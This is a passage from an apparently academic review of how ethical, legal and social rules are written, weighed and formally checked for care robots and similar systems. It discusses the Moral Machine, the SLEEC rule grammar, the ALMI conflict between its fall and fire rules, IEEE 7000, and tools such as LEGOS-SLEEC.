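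The sample was also self-selected, and the website specified with certainty who was a child and who would die, which no real car could determine. Awad and colleagues acknowledge both problems and warn policymakers not to treat the data as decisive. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) went further, calling the experiment "no basis for policymaking" in the title of their letter to *Nature*.

Researchers still use the data as a benchmark. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gave language models 10,000 such dilemmas and measured alignment as closeness to the average human preferences from the website. A model that ignored age would score lower on this measure. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) replaces the question of whom to spare with whom a robot should help first, and compares the answers with each culture's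 preferences. This is closer to what care robots do, but it keeps the forced choice, so Bigman and Gray's criticism still applies.

### What people expect of robots

Researchers have run smaller studies on what people want from robots in particular roles. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2022) used a story in which a doctor orders a nurse to medicate a patient by force. The nurse, a human or a robot, either obeys or refuses. In four experiments with 2,150 people in total, participants preferred the nurse who respected the patient's refusal. They also judged forced medication more harshly when a robot did it. In the first experiment, the difference was about one point on a seven-point scale, and participants gave similar ratings to human and robot nurses who refused the order.

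The German commission had reached much the same view through argument, holding that patients must keep the right to decide whether to take medicine that a robot lays out. Agreement between an expert body and an experiment is useful evidence for a norm. However, the medicine in the story was beneficial but not strictly necessary, and people might judge differently if the patient would otherwise die.

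Laakasuo and colleagues also interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97. Many were so concerned about the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot a robot was involved. Some thought force by a human nurse would be worse, because a human would know what they were doing. Others said a human could at least explain the order or check it with the doctor. A rating scale would not have revealed that last point, which an engineer could address by, for example, letting the resident speak to a person.

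People sometimes want robots to act rather than hold back. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) described a mine where a human or a robot could save four miners by an action that would kill one. In their second experiment, they analysed answers from 712 people in Japan and 422 in the US. In Japan, 50.6% thought the action permissible for a robot and 39.7% for a human, while Americans made almost no distinction (54.8% and 56.8%). With both countries combined, people blamed a robot more than a human for doing nothing. The Japanese participants were students with an average age of 21, while the Americans were online workers averaging 37, so culture may not be the only reason the two countries differed.

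People's judgments about what to permit beforehand can also differ from their judgments about whom to blame afterwards. Three studies that Scheutz co-wrote, about a national security dilemma, suggest that people hold humans and machines to the same norms but blame them differently. A panel that discusses only what a robot should do may therefore fail to predict how people will react to an accident.

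Asking people how they view robots is more reliable than relying on national stereotypes. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* describes a survey of 50 studies in which people in Japan and Korea viewed robots less positively than Westerners did, contrary to the common belief that Japanese people are more accepting of robots. Smaller differences may matter more to a designer. *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction* reports that Arab and German participants preferred different distances from a robot in a conversation task.

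### When majority votes contradict each other

Even a well-chosen group can reach contradictory conclusions by voting. Suppose three panel members review a recorded fall and all accept that the robot calls for help only if the person is in danger and unable to decide.

| | In danger? | Unable to decide? | Call for help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
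| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (2–1) |

Everyone has reasoned correctly, but the panel as a whole accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This happens because a different pair of members accepts each condition, and only A accepts both. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A group that votes on its rules one at a time can have the same problem without noticing, because nobody compares the results.

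If each member were equally likely to give any of the four possible pairs of answers, independently of the others, this would happen to a panel of three in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9%. As the panel grows, the chance approaches 25%. Real members see the same evidence and influence one another, so the true frequency could be quite different.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can always produce complete and consistent answers if it accepts any consistent views from members, counts members equally, and treats every question the same way. Each way out therefore has a cost:

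- The panel votes on the conditions and derives the result, so the robot calls. This overrides two of the three members on the outcome. It also rewards insincere voting, since B could block the call by denying that the person is in danger.
- The panel votes only on the result, so the robot does not call. The panel then has no agreed reason, and engineers learn nothing about the next fall.
- The panel requires a larger majority. If a share *t* of members accepts each condition, at least 2*t* − 1 accept both, so a threshold above three quarters guarantees that most members support the call. In a panel of three, that means unanimity, and many questions will stay undecided.
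- The panel adopts the consistent set of answers with the fewest disagreements with its members. Here the answers of A, B and C tie, with four disagreements each, so the panel still needs a tie-breaker.
- The panel gives each condition to a specialist, such as a nurse for danger and someone trained to assess mental capacity for the ability to decide. The other members lose their say.

Voting on the conditions is usually better for safety rules, because a robot needs conditions it can apply to cases nobody discussed. The panel should still look at the outcome before signing. If most members dislike it, a condition may be missing or badly worded. For example, B may think "unable to decide" means unconscious, while C includes people who are confused.

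### Should public opinion settle the matter?

The best argument for letting the public decide is that they bear the risk. An expert on braking has no special insight into whether a child's life should count for more than a pensioner's. In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, 16 participants (19%) doubted that robots could handle morality, and one of them asked about the programmer's opinions, "And who says that person is right?" A more practical argument, from Awad and colleagues, is that even if ethicists agreed on a solution, their work would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to use the vehicles.

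But the same question applies to a majority. Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the Moral Machine that makes people choose between black and white victims. The totals might reveal racial bias, which nobody should program into a car. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) objects to the results on age, weight and homelessness, and *The Immoral Machine* (2019) accuses the experiment of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" about morality, law and what the vehicles can do. Survey respondents also hear no evidence from the people who would lose out, and never have to justify their choices to a victim's family.

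On balance, public opinion should inform the people accountable for the norms, but should not determine the norms by itself. The Moral Machine dispute shows that adding an answer option can reverse a result, so such results are too fragile a basis for deciding who may be killed. There are also questions the majority should not decide, such as whether a competent adult may refuse help at home. Public opinion deserves more weight when the law leaves several options open, the risk falls on the public generally, and people have heard the arguments, as in a citizens' jury.

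Even if public preferences only inform the decision, a regulator who rejects a strong and stable one ought to publish the reasons. Awad and colleagues give the example of officials who refuse special protection for children. They would have to explain that choice, and probably explain it again after the first child's death.

### When no consensus comes

When a group cannot reach full agreement, Townsend and colleagues recommend using the points it does agree on to define the remaining dispute, and adopting a policy for disputes that nobody can resolve. The German commission did some of this when it published 20 rules, stated where its members had not agreed, and asked for further study.

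A group should first find out whether its members disagree about facts, wording or values. A trial may show how often people who refuse help later need an ambulance, and a dispute over what "confused" means may be resolved with a better definition. If members disagree about values, they can sometimes avoid the dispute by restricting where the system works. For example, the German rules suggest limiting automated vehicles to controllable traffic environments so that fewer dilemmas arise. When the risk falls almost entirely on one competent person, that person can choose.

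If none of this works, someone with legal responsibility has to decide. For example, the care provider might decide that when someone refuses help but seems confused, the robot connects them to a human responder, who then decides what to do. The provider should be named as the one that made this decision, tell residents about it before they accept the robot, and set a date to review it. If nobody is willing to take responsibility for any of the options, the robot should not be in the home.

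## Turning general principles into rules for one system

Once the participants are chosen, they can start turning principles into rules. In 2022, Townsend and colleagues set out a five-stage process for doing this, which later SLEEC methods build on. Their example is a robot that helps a person at home to get dressed and has to respond when the person asks it to open the curtains.

The robot can pick up and handle clothing, and its cameras track the person's body and limbs. It understands speech, talks, and has a touch screen. It can also open and close the curtains, switch the lights on and off, and call a remote support team by voice or video. The person wears a smartwatch that detects falls. While dressing the person, the robot also watches for signs that they are unwell or upset, as a human carer would.

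### From principles to a first draft

In the first stage, the group lists the principles that matter for this robot in this setting. Townsend and colleagues start with seven duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross: keeping promises, making amends, gratitude, avoiding harm, doing good, self-improvement and justice. They add autonomy, which is prominent in medical ethics, and look for others in laws, professional codes, religious texts and consultation with the public. They do not rank the principles because they think the importance of each depends on the situation. For the dressing robot, they choose doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and privacy.

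The second stage uses proxies to connect these principles to the robot's capabilities, meaning what it can sense, decide or do. A proxy is an observable or practical stand-in for a principle. The proxies for autonomy are the person's assent and instructions. Avoiding harm covers both physical and psychological harm, and privacy covers not being seen undressed and keeping personal information safe.

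Roboticists explain what the machine can do, and the group works out which capabilities could help or threaten each proxy. Voice recognition supports autonomy because it lets the person give instructions. A voice-only call lets someone in distress get help without a stranger seeing them undressed. Hardware details can matter too, since a camera-based motion sensor threatens privacy more than an infrared one.

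If a rule needs a capability that the robot lacks, the group has to drop the rule or ask the engineers to add the capability.

Each connection between a proxy and a capability suggests a draft rule. For example, the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to, and it calls support by video when the user is distressed and fully dressed.

### Refining the curtain rule

The draft curtain rule protects only autonomy. In the third stage, the group asks stakeholders and specialists what could go wrong with it, and the obvious concern is that the person may be undressed. Lawyers also look for legal duties at this stage. For example, a robot that infers distress from someone's face may have to tell them it is doing so.

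The fourth stage deals with conflicts, where the robot ought to do two things but can't do both. Here it ought to follow the instruction and also protect the person's privacy. The group judges which matters more in this situation and writes a defeater, an "unless" clause that cancels or replaces the rule's normal response.

In the fifth stage, the group notes how the change affects each principle and how severe any harm is. The group then takes the revised rule back to the third stage, because an exception can cause new problems. Here, a refusal could badly upset the person. Townsend and colleagues treat that as a severe harm and add a second exception.

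| Version | When the user asks for the curtains to be opened | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The robot opens them | Respects autonomy |
| With one exception | If the user is undressed, the robot keeps them closed and explains why | Better for privacy; worse for autonomy and psychological health |
| With both exceptions | If the undressed user is highly distressed, the robot opens them | Better for autonomy and psychological health; worse for privacy |

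The group repeats this loop until nobody raises a further concern, or until more changes would not make anyone more confident in the rule.

The second exception is debatable. A highly distressed person may be unable to judge well whether they mind being seen, and may regret it later. Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) put a version of the rule into robot software in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*. Their robot warns the user before it opens the curtains, which has almost no downside. Townsend and colleagues also suggest an exception for when the lights are off at night, because nobody could see in. The robot controls the lights, so after dark it could offer to switch them off before refusing to open the curtains.

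### The grammar of a rule

The SLEEC researchers have developed a small formal language for such rules, so that software can check them. A rule has up to five parts:

- The trigger is the event that brings the rule into play.
- The condition, which is optional, is something that must also be true.
- The response is what the robot then does or refrains from doing.
- The time limit, also optional, is how long the robot has.
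- Each defeater gives an exception, usually with a replacement response. If it has no replacement, the rule simply does not apply.

Calinescu and colleagues separate events, which happen at a particular moment, from measures, which the robot can look up when it needs them. A smoke alarm going off is an event, and whether the user is busy is a measure. Both must correspond to the robot's capabilities.

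Townsend and colleagues kept the word "unless" in their rules, although a programmer could rewrite "if A, then B, unless C" as "if A and not C, then B". In their 2025 paper on normative conflict, they explain that lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists advised keeping it, and that it makes a rule with several exceptions easier to read.

Chains of exceptions can still be ambiguous. Suppose the user is highly distressed but fully dressed. In Casadei and colleagues' formula, a later exception counts only if the earlier ones also hold, so the robot opens the curtains without a warning. Calinescu and colleagues say that exceptions take effect when at least one holds, which suggests that the robot would give the warning. The difference hardly matters for curtains, but a group should find out how its software evaluates a chain of exceptions before approving one.

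The language also treats "undressed" as either true or false, although someone may be wearing a shirt and no trousers. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. That could represent partial undress better, but someone would still have to decide what degree of undress is too much.

### ALMI and its three rules

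The rules for the ALMI robot are an example of a finished set. *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)*, a page in the Normative Requirements Repository, a public collection of rule sets, describes a wheeled robot between 110 and 140 cm tall, with one arm that can lift 3 kg. The robot has two tasks: helping someone cook a simple pasta dish, and calling for help after a fall or in a fire. It gives spoken cooking instructions, fetches ingredients, and reminds the user where to find things it can't reach. Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped to define the two tasks.

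Some of ALMI's capabilities exist only because of the principles. Calinescu and colleagues added a mealtime timer, a check on whether the user is busy, and a way to postpone a reminder, all for the sake of doing good and respecting autonomy. They added the check for assent after considering existing ethical frameworks. They then give these rules:

| Rule | Trigger | Response and time limit | Unless | Principle |
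|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | It is time for a meal | Tell the user within 10 minutes | The user is busy; then remind them later | Doing good, with an exception for autonomy |
| R2 | The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | No exception | Avoiding harm |
| R3 | The robot detects a person on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | The person does not assent; then do not call for 4 minutes | Avoiding harm, with an exception for autonomy |

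Calinescu and colleagues link R3's exception to autonomy. They do not assign a principle to R2 or to the main part of R3, but the natural reading is that both are meant to avoid harm. R3 also does not specify what the robot does after the four minutes, and it contradicts R2 if the smoke alarm sounds soon after the person has refused help.

An earlier and fuller rule set for ALMI, also in the Normative Requirements Repository, has 21 numbered rules. Its smoke-alarm rule makes an exception if the user switches the alarm off and it does not restart. In that case, the robot opens the windows, asks whether the user is all right and informs the caregiver. R2 has no such exception, so a robot following it would call emergency support even if burnt toast had set off the alarm. Calinescu and colleagues probably simplified the rule for illustration, but a real user would soon want the exception restored.

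### When the user refuses medication

The 2025 paper by Townsend and colleagues applies the same grammar to a harder case, in which a care robot reminds someone to take their medicine and the person refuses. To work out what should happen, the paper uses a decision ladder, a diagram that human-factors researchers use to map how people make decisions.

The left side of the ladder goes up from an alert to an understanding of the situation. The robot's timer goes off, the robot reminds the user, the user refuses, and the robot checks what kind of medicine it is. At the top, someone predicts the consequences of each option and weighs them against the goals. The right side goes down from the chosen option to the tasks and procedures that carry it out.

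Townsend and colleagues think a robot can handle both sides, which need only practised reactions and stored rules. They leave the top to people such as patients, carers and health practitioners, because avoiding harm conflicts with autonomy there. These people should choose as if they did not know whether they would be the patient, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls.

Designers would normally fill in the ladder by interviewing stakeholders such as patients and nurses. But this case is hypothetical, and Townsend and colleagues leave collecting that input to future work. Their ladder therefore shows where patients and nurses should have a say, but not what they would choose.

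The simplest version of the ladder has two outcomes. If the medicine is critical to the user's health, preventing harm comes first, and if it is not, the user's choice does. Adding urgency and repeated refusals gives four rules:

- If the medicine is critical and urgent, such as an asthma inhaler, the robot administers it and calls support immediately.
- If the medicine is critical but less urgent, such as an antibiotic, the robot holds off for two hours before administering it and calling support.
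- If the medicine is not critical, such as a vitamin, the robot does not administer it and counts the refusal.
- If the user has refused a non-critical medicine ten times in a row, the robot calls support and restarts the count.

Urgency changes how long the robot waits, but not whose view prevails. The delay is useful because the user may change their mind or a nurse may have time to talk to them.

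The rules for critical medicine make no exception for someone who understands the risk and refuses anyway, which is a serious gap. English law allows a competent adult to refuse even life-saving treatment. Participants in Laakasuo and colleagues' experiments also disapproved of forced medication, especially when a robot did it. A better rule would have the robot either check whether the person is able to decide or call support without administering anything. Townsend and colleagues say they are showing how people's choices can become rules, not claiming that any of these choices is morally correct. That is a fair defence of the method, but nobody should copy the rules into a real robot.

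The formal versions of the rules also differ from the English ones in three ways:

- In English, the robot waits two hours before giving the antibiotic. In the formal rule, two hours is the deadline, so the robot could give it after five minutes.
- In English, the delay covers medicines of moderate or low urgency. The formal rule covers only low urgency, so the robot would have to give a moderately urgent medicine within one minute.
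- In English, the robot does not administer a vitamin that the user refuses. The formal rule only makes it count the refusal, and nothing in it forbids giving the vitamin.

All three are easy to correct. But the robot would follow different rules from the English ones a patient or nurse might have approved, and its rules would lack the ban that protected the patient's choice.

### Two standards that cover similar ground

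SLEEC rules apply only to the machine, while IEEE 7000, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2021, also covers the organisation that builds the machine. The 79-page text took five years to write, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (2022), and 93% of the 77 experts who voted approved it. It has since also become an international standard, numbered 24748-7000 (IEEE, 2022).

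In *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) say that a team must first study how and where people will use the system. The team and a broad group of stakeholders then work out what good or harm the system would do if a great many people used it, how it would affect those people's character in the long run, and which of the team members' own principles it bears on. A specialist called a Value Lead guides the discussion.

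The team groups the answers into core values, which managers and stakeholder representatives rank. The team then turns each value into "ethical value requirements", ideally with testable thresholds, and records them in a Value Register. Finally, it uses a risk assessment to derive the technical requirements.

The SLEEC process weighs principles again for each rule instead of using a ranking. If a company ranked privacy above autonomy and applied the ranking strictly, the dressing robot would keep the curtains closed however upset the user became. Deciding case by case seems better for a care robot, although it takes longer and can produce rules that don't fit together.

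An advantage of IEEE 7000 is that some of its requirements concern people. Spiekermann and Winkler give the example of a shop app with a button for calling staff, which is useless unless the shop employs enough staff to respond. ALMI has the same weakness. R3 achieves nothing if nobody answers the robot's call, and no SLEEC rule can oblige anyone to answer.

The evidence from practice is encouraging but limited. Across three case studies, each stakeholder identified 16 to 19 values on average. Students who examined a telemedicine start-up in Vienna found 54 ways its platform could violate values and 63 values it could promote. The questions generate plenty of ideas, but these counts don't show that the resulting products were better. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, so an independent trial would provide stronger evidence.

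BS 8611 is a British standard for robots, first published in 2016 and since revised. It extends hazard analysis to ethical harms, such as deceiving users, invading their privacy or making them too dependent on the robot. A team using the standard identifies the ethical hazards, estimates the risk from each, and decides how to reduce it and how to check that the measure works. The resulting ethical risk assessment has a format that safety engineers will find familiar.

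For a fall-detecting robot, such an assessment could list being overruled at home as a harm, but the team would still need something like the SLEEC process to weigh it against other harms and write the rule. Townsend and colleagues cite BS 8611 as a source of principles, but neither they nor Calinescu and colleagues report how a team fared with it, so the case for using BS 8611 rests more on its similarity to established safety practice than on results.

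### Objections to the method

A rule can leave out much of the principle behind it. A robot could follow the curtain rule perfectly and still record everything the user says. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge this loss, but reply that rules are only meant to put certain key features of a principle into practice, and that a principle becomes manageable once someone has specified what it requires in a particular setting. This is a good answer as long as nobody treats compliance with the rules as proof that the robot respects privacy in general.

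Another objection is that no list of exceptions is ever complete. Townsend and colleagues also agree with this, quoting Alan Turing's 1950 remark that no set of rules could cover every conceivable circumstance. They add that a rule containing every possible exception would be too long for anyone to learn or use. They therefore treat each rule as a default that people can extend when they discover a new problem.

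The weak point in this reply is the decision to stop. A group may run out of concerns about a bad rule because nobody in it knows enough to object. For example, the fuller ALMI rule set requires the robot to inform the caregiver when the time since the last meal exceeds 28,800, which is eight hours if the unit is seconds. Many people go longer than that between dinner and breakfast, so the caregiver might get a message almost every morning. Someone who had worked as a carer would probably have noticed this problem. Calinescu and colleagues say that formal criteria for when to stop still need to be developed.

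The complaint that experts impose their own norms also applies to the choice of principles. If the group had left privacy off its list, the curtain rule might never have gained its first exception. Townsend and colleagues respond by starting from a broad list and adding to it through consultation, and they note that moral philosophers have converged on a fairly small set of basic principles. This makes a group less likely to miss a principle altogether, but its members still decide which principle matters more in each case. The Normative Requirements Repository lists four people who wrote ALMI's fuller rule set, with expertise in computer science, engineering, psychology and law, and none is listed as a carer or a potential user.

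## Finding and settling conflicts between rules

Each of ALMI's three rules looks reasonable alone, but the robot has to follow all of them at once, and two of them can conflict. A rule set can also be defective because it prevents the system from doing its job or fails to rule out a harm that everyone wanted to prevent.

People reading a list of rules often miss these defects because many appear only when events happen in a particular order. Software can search for them, but people still have to decide how to fix the ones it finds.

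### Five kinds of defect

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines the defects by comparing sets of possible histories, which are timed records of events and sensor readings. Let L(R) be the set of histories that break none of the rules in R, D the set of histories that contain some behaviour the system needs to be capable of, and H the set of histories that contain a known harm.

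| Defect | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant rule *r* | L(R without *r*) ⊆ L(R) | Removing the rule allows nothing new |
| Rule *r* that can never be obeyed | No history in L(R) triggers *r* | Whenever the rule applies, the system has to break some rule |
| Conflict only in some situations | Some history breaks no rule up to the moment it triggers *r*, but no continuation of it is in L(R) | The system has done nothing wrong so far and is now bound to |
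| Set too strict | L(R) ∩ D = ∅ | The system cannot do what it is for without breaking a rule |
| Set too weak | L(R) ∩ H ≠ ∅ | The system can cause the harm while following every rule |

Suppose one rule requires the dressing robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is undressed. A second rule requires it to give a signal when it receives such a request, with the same exception, and a third requires it to open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. The first rule is redundant because the other two already guarantee that the curtains open within 30 minutes. It would matter again if someone changed the third rule's limit from 20 minutes to 40. Redundancy does no immediate harm, but a group that later edits one version of a rule and forgets the other can create a conflict.

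Suppose someone adds a rule that the robot must not open the curtains within 40 minutes of a request. Every request from a dressed user then forces the robot to break either this rule or the 30-minute rule. The robot can't avoid the conflict, because it doesn't control what people ask for.

Rules for how a robot responds to a fall can be too strict even if they don't conflict. Suppose the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a user's fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. It must then leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it can't stay for at least half an hour, even if the designers wanted it to.

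The original curtain rule is also too weak to protect privacy. It requires the robot to open the curtains unless the user is undressed. This exception only cancels the duty to open them, although most people would take it to mean that the robot must keep them closed. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, give the example of a colleague who attends a meeting unless she is in Rome. Listeners assume that she misses the meeting if she is in Rome, but the speaker could add, without contradiction, that she may attend remotely. To protect an undressed user, the group has to write an explicit ban on opening the curtains. The formal medication rule discussed earlier has the same defect, because it counts refusals of a vitamin but never forbids giving it.

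### The conflict between ALMI's fall and fire rules

ALMI's rule R3 bans an emergency call for four minutes if a person who has fallen does not assent to it. R2 requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the person falls and refuses help, and the alarm sounds a minute later, R2 requires a call before R3's ban ends.

| Minute | What happens | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person falls and refuses help | R3 bans a call until minute 4 |
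| 1 | The smoke alarm sounds | R2 requires a call by minute 3 |
| 3 | The R2 deadline arrives | The robot must call and must not call |
| 4 | The R3 ban ends | A call is now too late for R2 |

With these figures, the rules conflict if the alarm sounds within two minutes after the fall. If it sounds later, the robot can wait for the ban to end and still meet the deadline. Calinescu and colleagues give the ban as four minutes in their table of rules and three in their explanation, but the alarm at minute 1 causes a conflict either way.

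R3 is also too strict for the robot's purpose. An unconscious person cannot assent, so a robot that follows the rule literally leaves them on the floor.

Calinescu and colleagues revise the rule to fix both defects. The ban now applies only if the person is responsive and does not assent, and it lasts one minute instead of four. The robot therefore needs a new capability to check whether the person is responsive, which might involve asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response. A deaf person, or someone too annoyed to answer, might count as unresponsive and get an unwanted call, but that is much less serious than leaving an unconscious person without help.

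The shorter ban resolves the conflict in the timeline, because the robot can call between minutes 1 and 3, but the two rules can still conflict in other cases. Suppose the alarm sounds 1.5 minutes before the fall and the robot has not yet called, which R2 allows. The person then falls, responds and refuses help. R2 requires a call within the next half minute, but the revised R3 bans one for a full minute. The same conflict occurs whenever the alarm sounds between one and two minutes before the fall and the robot has not called by the time the person falls. The robot would avoid this if it always called within seconds of an alarm, but no rule requires it to.

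The repair also has a drawback unrelated to logic. A refusal used to guarantee four minutes without a call, but now it guarantees only one, after which the robot may call regardless of what the resident wants. The resident might reasonably object that this fixes a timing problem by removing most of their protection.

The obvious alternative is to give the fire rule explicit priority, so that a smoke alarm cancels the ban.

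| Repair | Alarm 1 minute after the fall | Alarm 1.5 minutes before the fall, no call yet | What a refusal guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (four-minute ban) | Conflict | Conflict | Four minutes without a call |
| One-minute ban | No conflict | Conflict | One minute without a call |
| Four-minute ban, but fire has priority | No conflict | No conflict | Four minutes without a call, unless the alarm sounds |

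Priority seems better here. It works whatever the order of events, and it can be justified to the resident, because a fire may endanger the neighbours too, while refusing help after a fall mainly puts the resident at risk. The main drawback is that a false alarm from burnt toast can now override a refusal, so the missing exception for false alarms matters more.

The group could write the priority into R3 as an exception, but the SLEEC language evaluates an exception only when the rule's trigger occurs. An exception for a sounding smoke alarm would therefore cover an alarm that started before the fall, but not one that starts a minute later, when the ban is already running. Combining this exception with a ban of slightly under two minutes would cover both cases as long as the alarm keeps sounding.

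Calinescu and colleagues instead mention priority when they describe the software that enforces the rules on the working robot, where a smoke alarm counts as a "higher-priority trigger" and lifts the ban. But their revised rules do not include this priority, so a carer who approved them would not know about it, and a checker given only the rules would still find the conflict.

### How the checkers work

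*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that compares rules two at a time. Its software, SLEEC-TK, turns each rule into a process, a mathematical description of what may happen next and when. An event called a "tock" marks each unit of time. The software then combines the two processes, keeping only the behaviour that both rules allow.

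A model checker explores every state the combined process can reach and looks for dead ends. The ALMI example has a dead end at minute 3, because time cannot move on without a call and R3 bans the call. The software skips pairs of rules that have no events or measures in common. Getir Yaman and colleagues chose this notation partly because engineers can reuse it later to check whether a robot's design follows the rules.

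Comparing pairs misses defects that involve three rules. The 30-minute curtain rule is redundant only because of two other rules together, so no pairwise comparison would reveal it. Pairwise checks can also make a conflict look less serious than it is. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, give an abstract example that could look like this for a care robot:

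- When the person falls, the robot calls a carer within five minutes.
- When the robot calls a carer, it sends a camera picture within five minutes.
- When the person falls, the robot sends no pictures for ten minutes.

Checking only the last two rules shows that a problem arises if the robot happens to call a carer soon after a fall. It does not show that the first rule requires this call, which means every fall forces the robot to break a rule.

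LEGOS-SLEEC, which Feng, Townsend and colleagues developed, checks the whole set at once. It translates the rules into logical formulas and asks a solver, a program that searches for solutions to such formulas, whether any history satisfies all of them together with one extra statement. The extra statement depends on the defect:

- To find a rule that can never be obeyed, the software adds the statement that the rule's trigger occurs. The rule is defective if there is no solution.
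- To find a redundant rule, it removes the rule and adds the statement that the system breaks it. The rule is redundant if there is no solution.
- To find out whether the set is too strict, it adds the desired behaviour. The set is too strict if there is no solution.
- To find out whether the set is too weak, it adds the harm. Any solution is an example of how the harm could happen while the system follows every rule.

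When there is no solution, the solver produces a proof, which the software uses to highlight the clauses responsible. This helps a lawyer or nurse, who needs to know which words to change.

Conflicts that arise only in some situations are harder to find, because the software has to identify a sequence of events after which every possible continuation breaks a rule. LEGOS-SLEEC simplifies the search by looking only for moments when a rule requires a response that other rules already block. The conflicts it finds are real, but it misses those in which nothing directly blocks the required response, so the rules may still conflict even if it finds nothing.

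Both methods treat the names of events as labels without meaning. Suppose that when a robot's battery is low, one rule requires it to mute its notifications and another requires it to send the user a warning. Neither checker would find a conflict, because the rules don't include the fact that a muted robot cannot deliver a warning. A checker also cannot detect that a set of rules is too weak to prevent a harm that nobody listed.

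Troquard and colleagues propose a simpler method that translates rules into ordinary true-or-false logic. Engineers can then use widely available software to check the rules for consistency and work out what the robot ought to do at a given moment. But their general pattern for a rule has no deadlines, so it could represent the clash between calling and not calling, but not the difference between a four-minute ban and a one-minute ban, which the published ALMI repair relies on.

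Whatever the method, a group should repair the worst defects first. Feng, Marsso and colleagues recommend dealing first with rules that can never be obeyed, then with conflicts in particular situations, then with rule sets that are too strict or too weak, and finally with redundancy. This order matters because conflicts hide other defects. If any fall forces the robot to break a rule, L(R) contains no history with a fall, so the software will not find any harm that begins with one. After making repairs, the group has to run the checks again because a repair can introduce a new conflict.

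### What the checkers have found

The largest test of LEGOS-SLEEC covered nine systems, including ALMI, the dressing robot, a drone that treats tree diseases and a system that keeps drivers attentive. Eight specialists, among them an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules. They reviewed and agreed on the rules by hand before the software checked them.

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports that the work uncovered 40 defects. The original paper by Feng and colleagues gives 62 in its summary, but its detailed results add up to 68, so the exact total is uncertain. The 68 consist of 20 conflicts in particular situations, 8 redundant rules, 2 cases in which the rules were too strict, and 38 in which they were too weak. The specialists dismissed another six warnings about rules being too weak as irrelevant. The software found no rule that could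 never be obeyed, probably because the manual review had already removed the obvious contradictions.

People need help finding conflicts like these 20, because someone reading the rules would have to imagine the right combination of circumstances. Each conflict involved only two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 measures that the system could read. The software analysed each rule set in under a minute.

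The specialists' repairs added a rule in 60% of cases, refined one in 23%, removed one in 10% and merged rules in 7%. Some of the results are public. The University of Toronto's *CSI Cobot*, a rule set for a factory robot that works beside people, marks the stakeholders' corrections in blue.

This is good evidence that careful people leave defects in their rules and that software can find them, but weaker evidence that other groups would benefit as much. The specialists co-wrote the paper, although they did not build the tool, and the study had no comparison group. It also did not test whether systems with the repaired rules behaved better.

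Kolyakov and colleagues later improved how the tool explains defects, because users had complained that it listed every sensor reading at every moment. The new version shows only the readings that appear in the conflicting rules. In a test, a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor each resolved a conflict 23% to 60% faster with the new version. However, each person used the two versions on different systems, and the new version also autocompleted words as they typed. When a rule set was too weak, the tool's list of relevant rules helped if it had three entries but was less useful with nine.

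### Using language models to find hidden conflicts

In the battery example, someone has to tell the checker that muting notifications and sending a warning are incompatible. People rarely write such facts down because they seem obvious. Feng, Marsso and colleagues therefore used a language model, GPT-4, to suggest relations between a system's events and measures, for example that two events cannot happen together or that one always comes before another. Their method, RAINCOAT, filters out suggestions that contradict each other, presents the rest to stakeholders for approval, and passes the approved relations to LEGOS-SLEEC.

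They tried this on the same nine systems. The model proposed 103 relations, and most of the four specialists who reviewed them judged 53 correct. Adding these relations exposed 13 new defects, made up of 6 rules that could never be obeyed and 7 redundant ones. All 13 defects came from only three systems, with 9 from DAISY, a robot that helps assess patients in emergency departments.

The result is better than a 51% success rate suggests, because a wrong relation takes up only a little of a reviewer's time, while a rule that can never be obeyed could cause trouble every time it applies. Reviewing a whole system took between 4 and 30 minutes. But the relations must be reviewed, because a false one could make the checker report a conflict that doesn't exist, and someone might then weaken a good rule to fix it.

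Feng and colleagues also compared ways of writing rules, using two pairs of specialists and two systems: Tabiat, a phone app for people with chronic lung disease, and Casper, a robot for people with dementia. With guidance, the specialists worked through the system's capabilities and matched them to principles, much as in the five-stage process described earlier.

| Method | Who wrote the rules | System | Rules | Conflicts left | Redundant rules left |
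|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance, manual review | Philosopher and psychologist | Tabiat | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Guidance, manual review | Lawyer and doctor | Casper | 57 | 24 | 12 |
| Guidance and software checks | Lawyer and doctor | Tabiat | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Guidance and software checks | Philosopher and psychologist | Casper | 26 | 0 | 0 |

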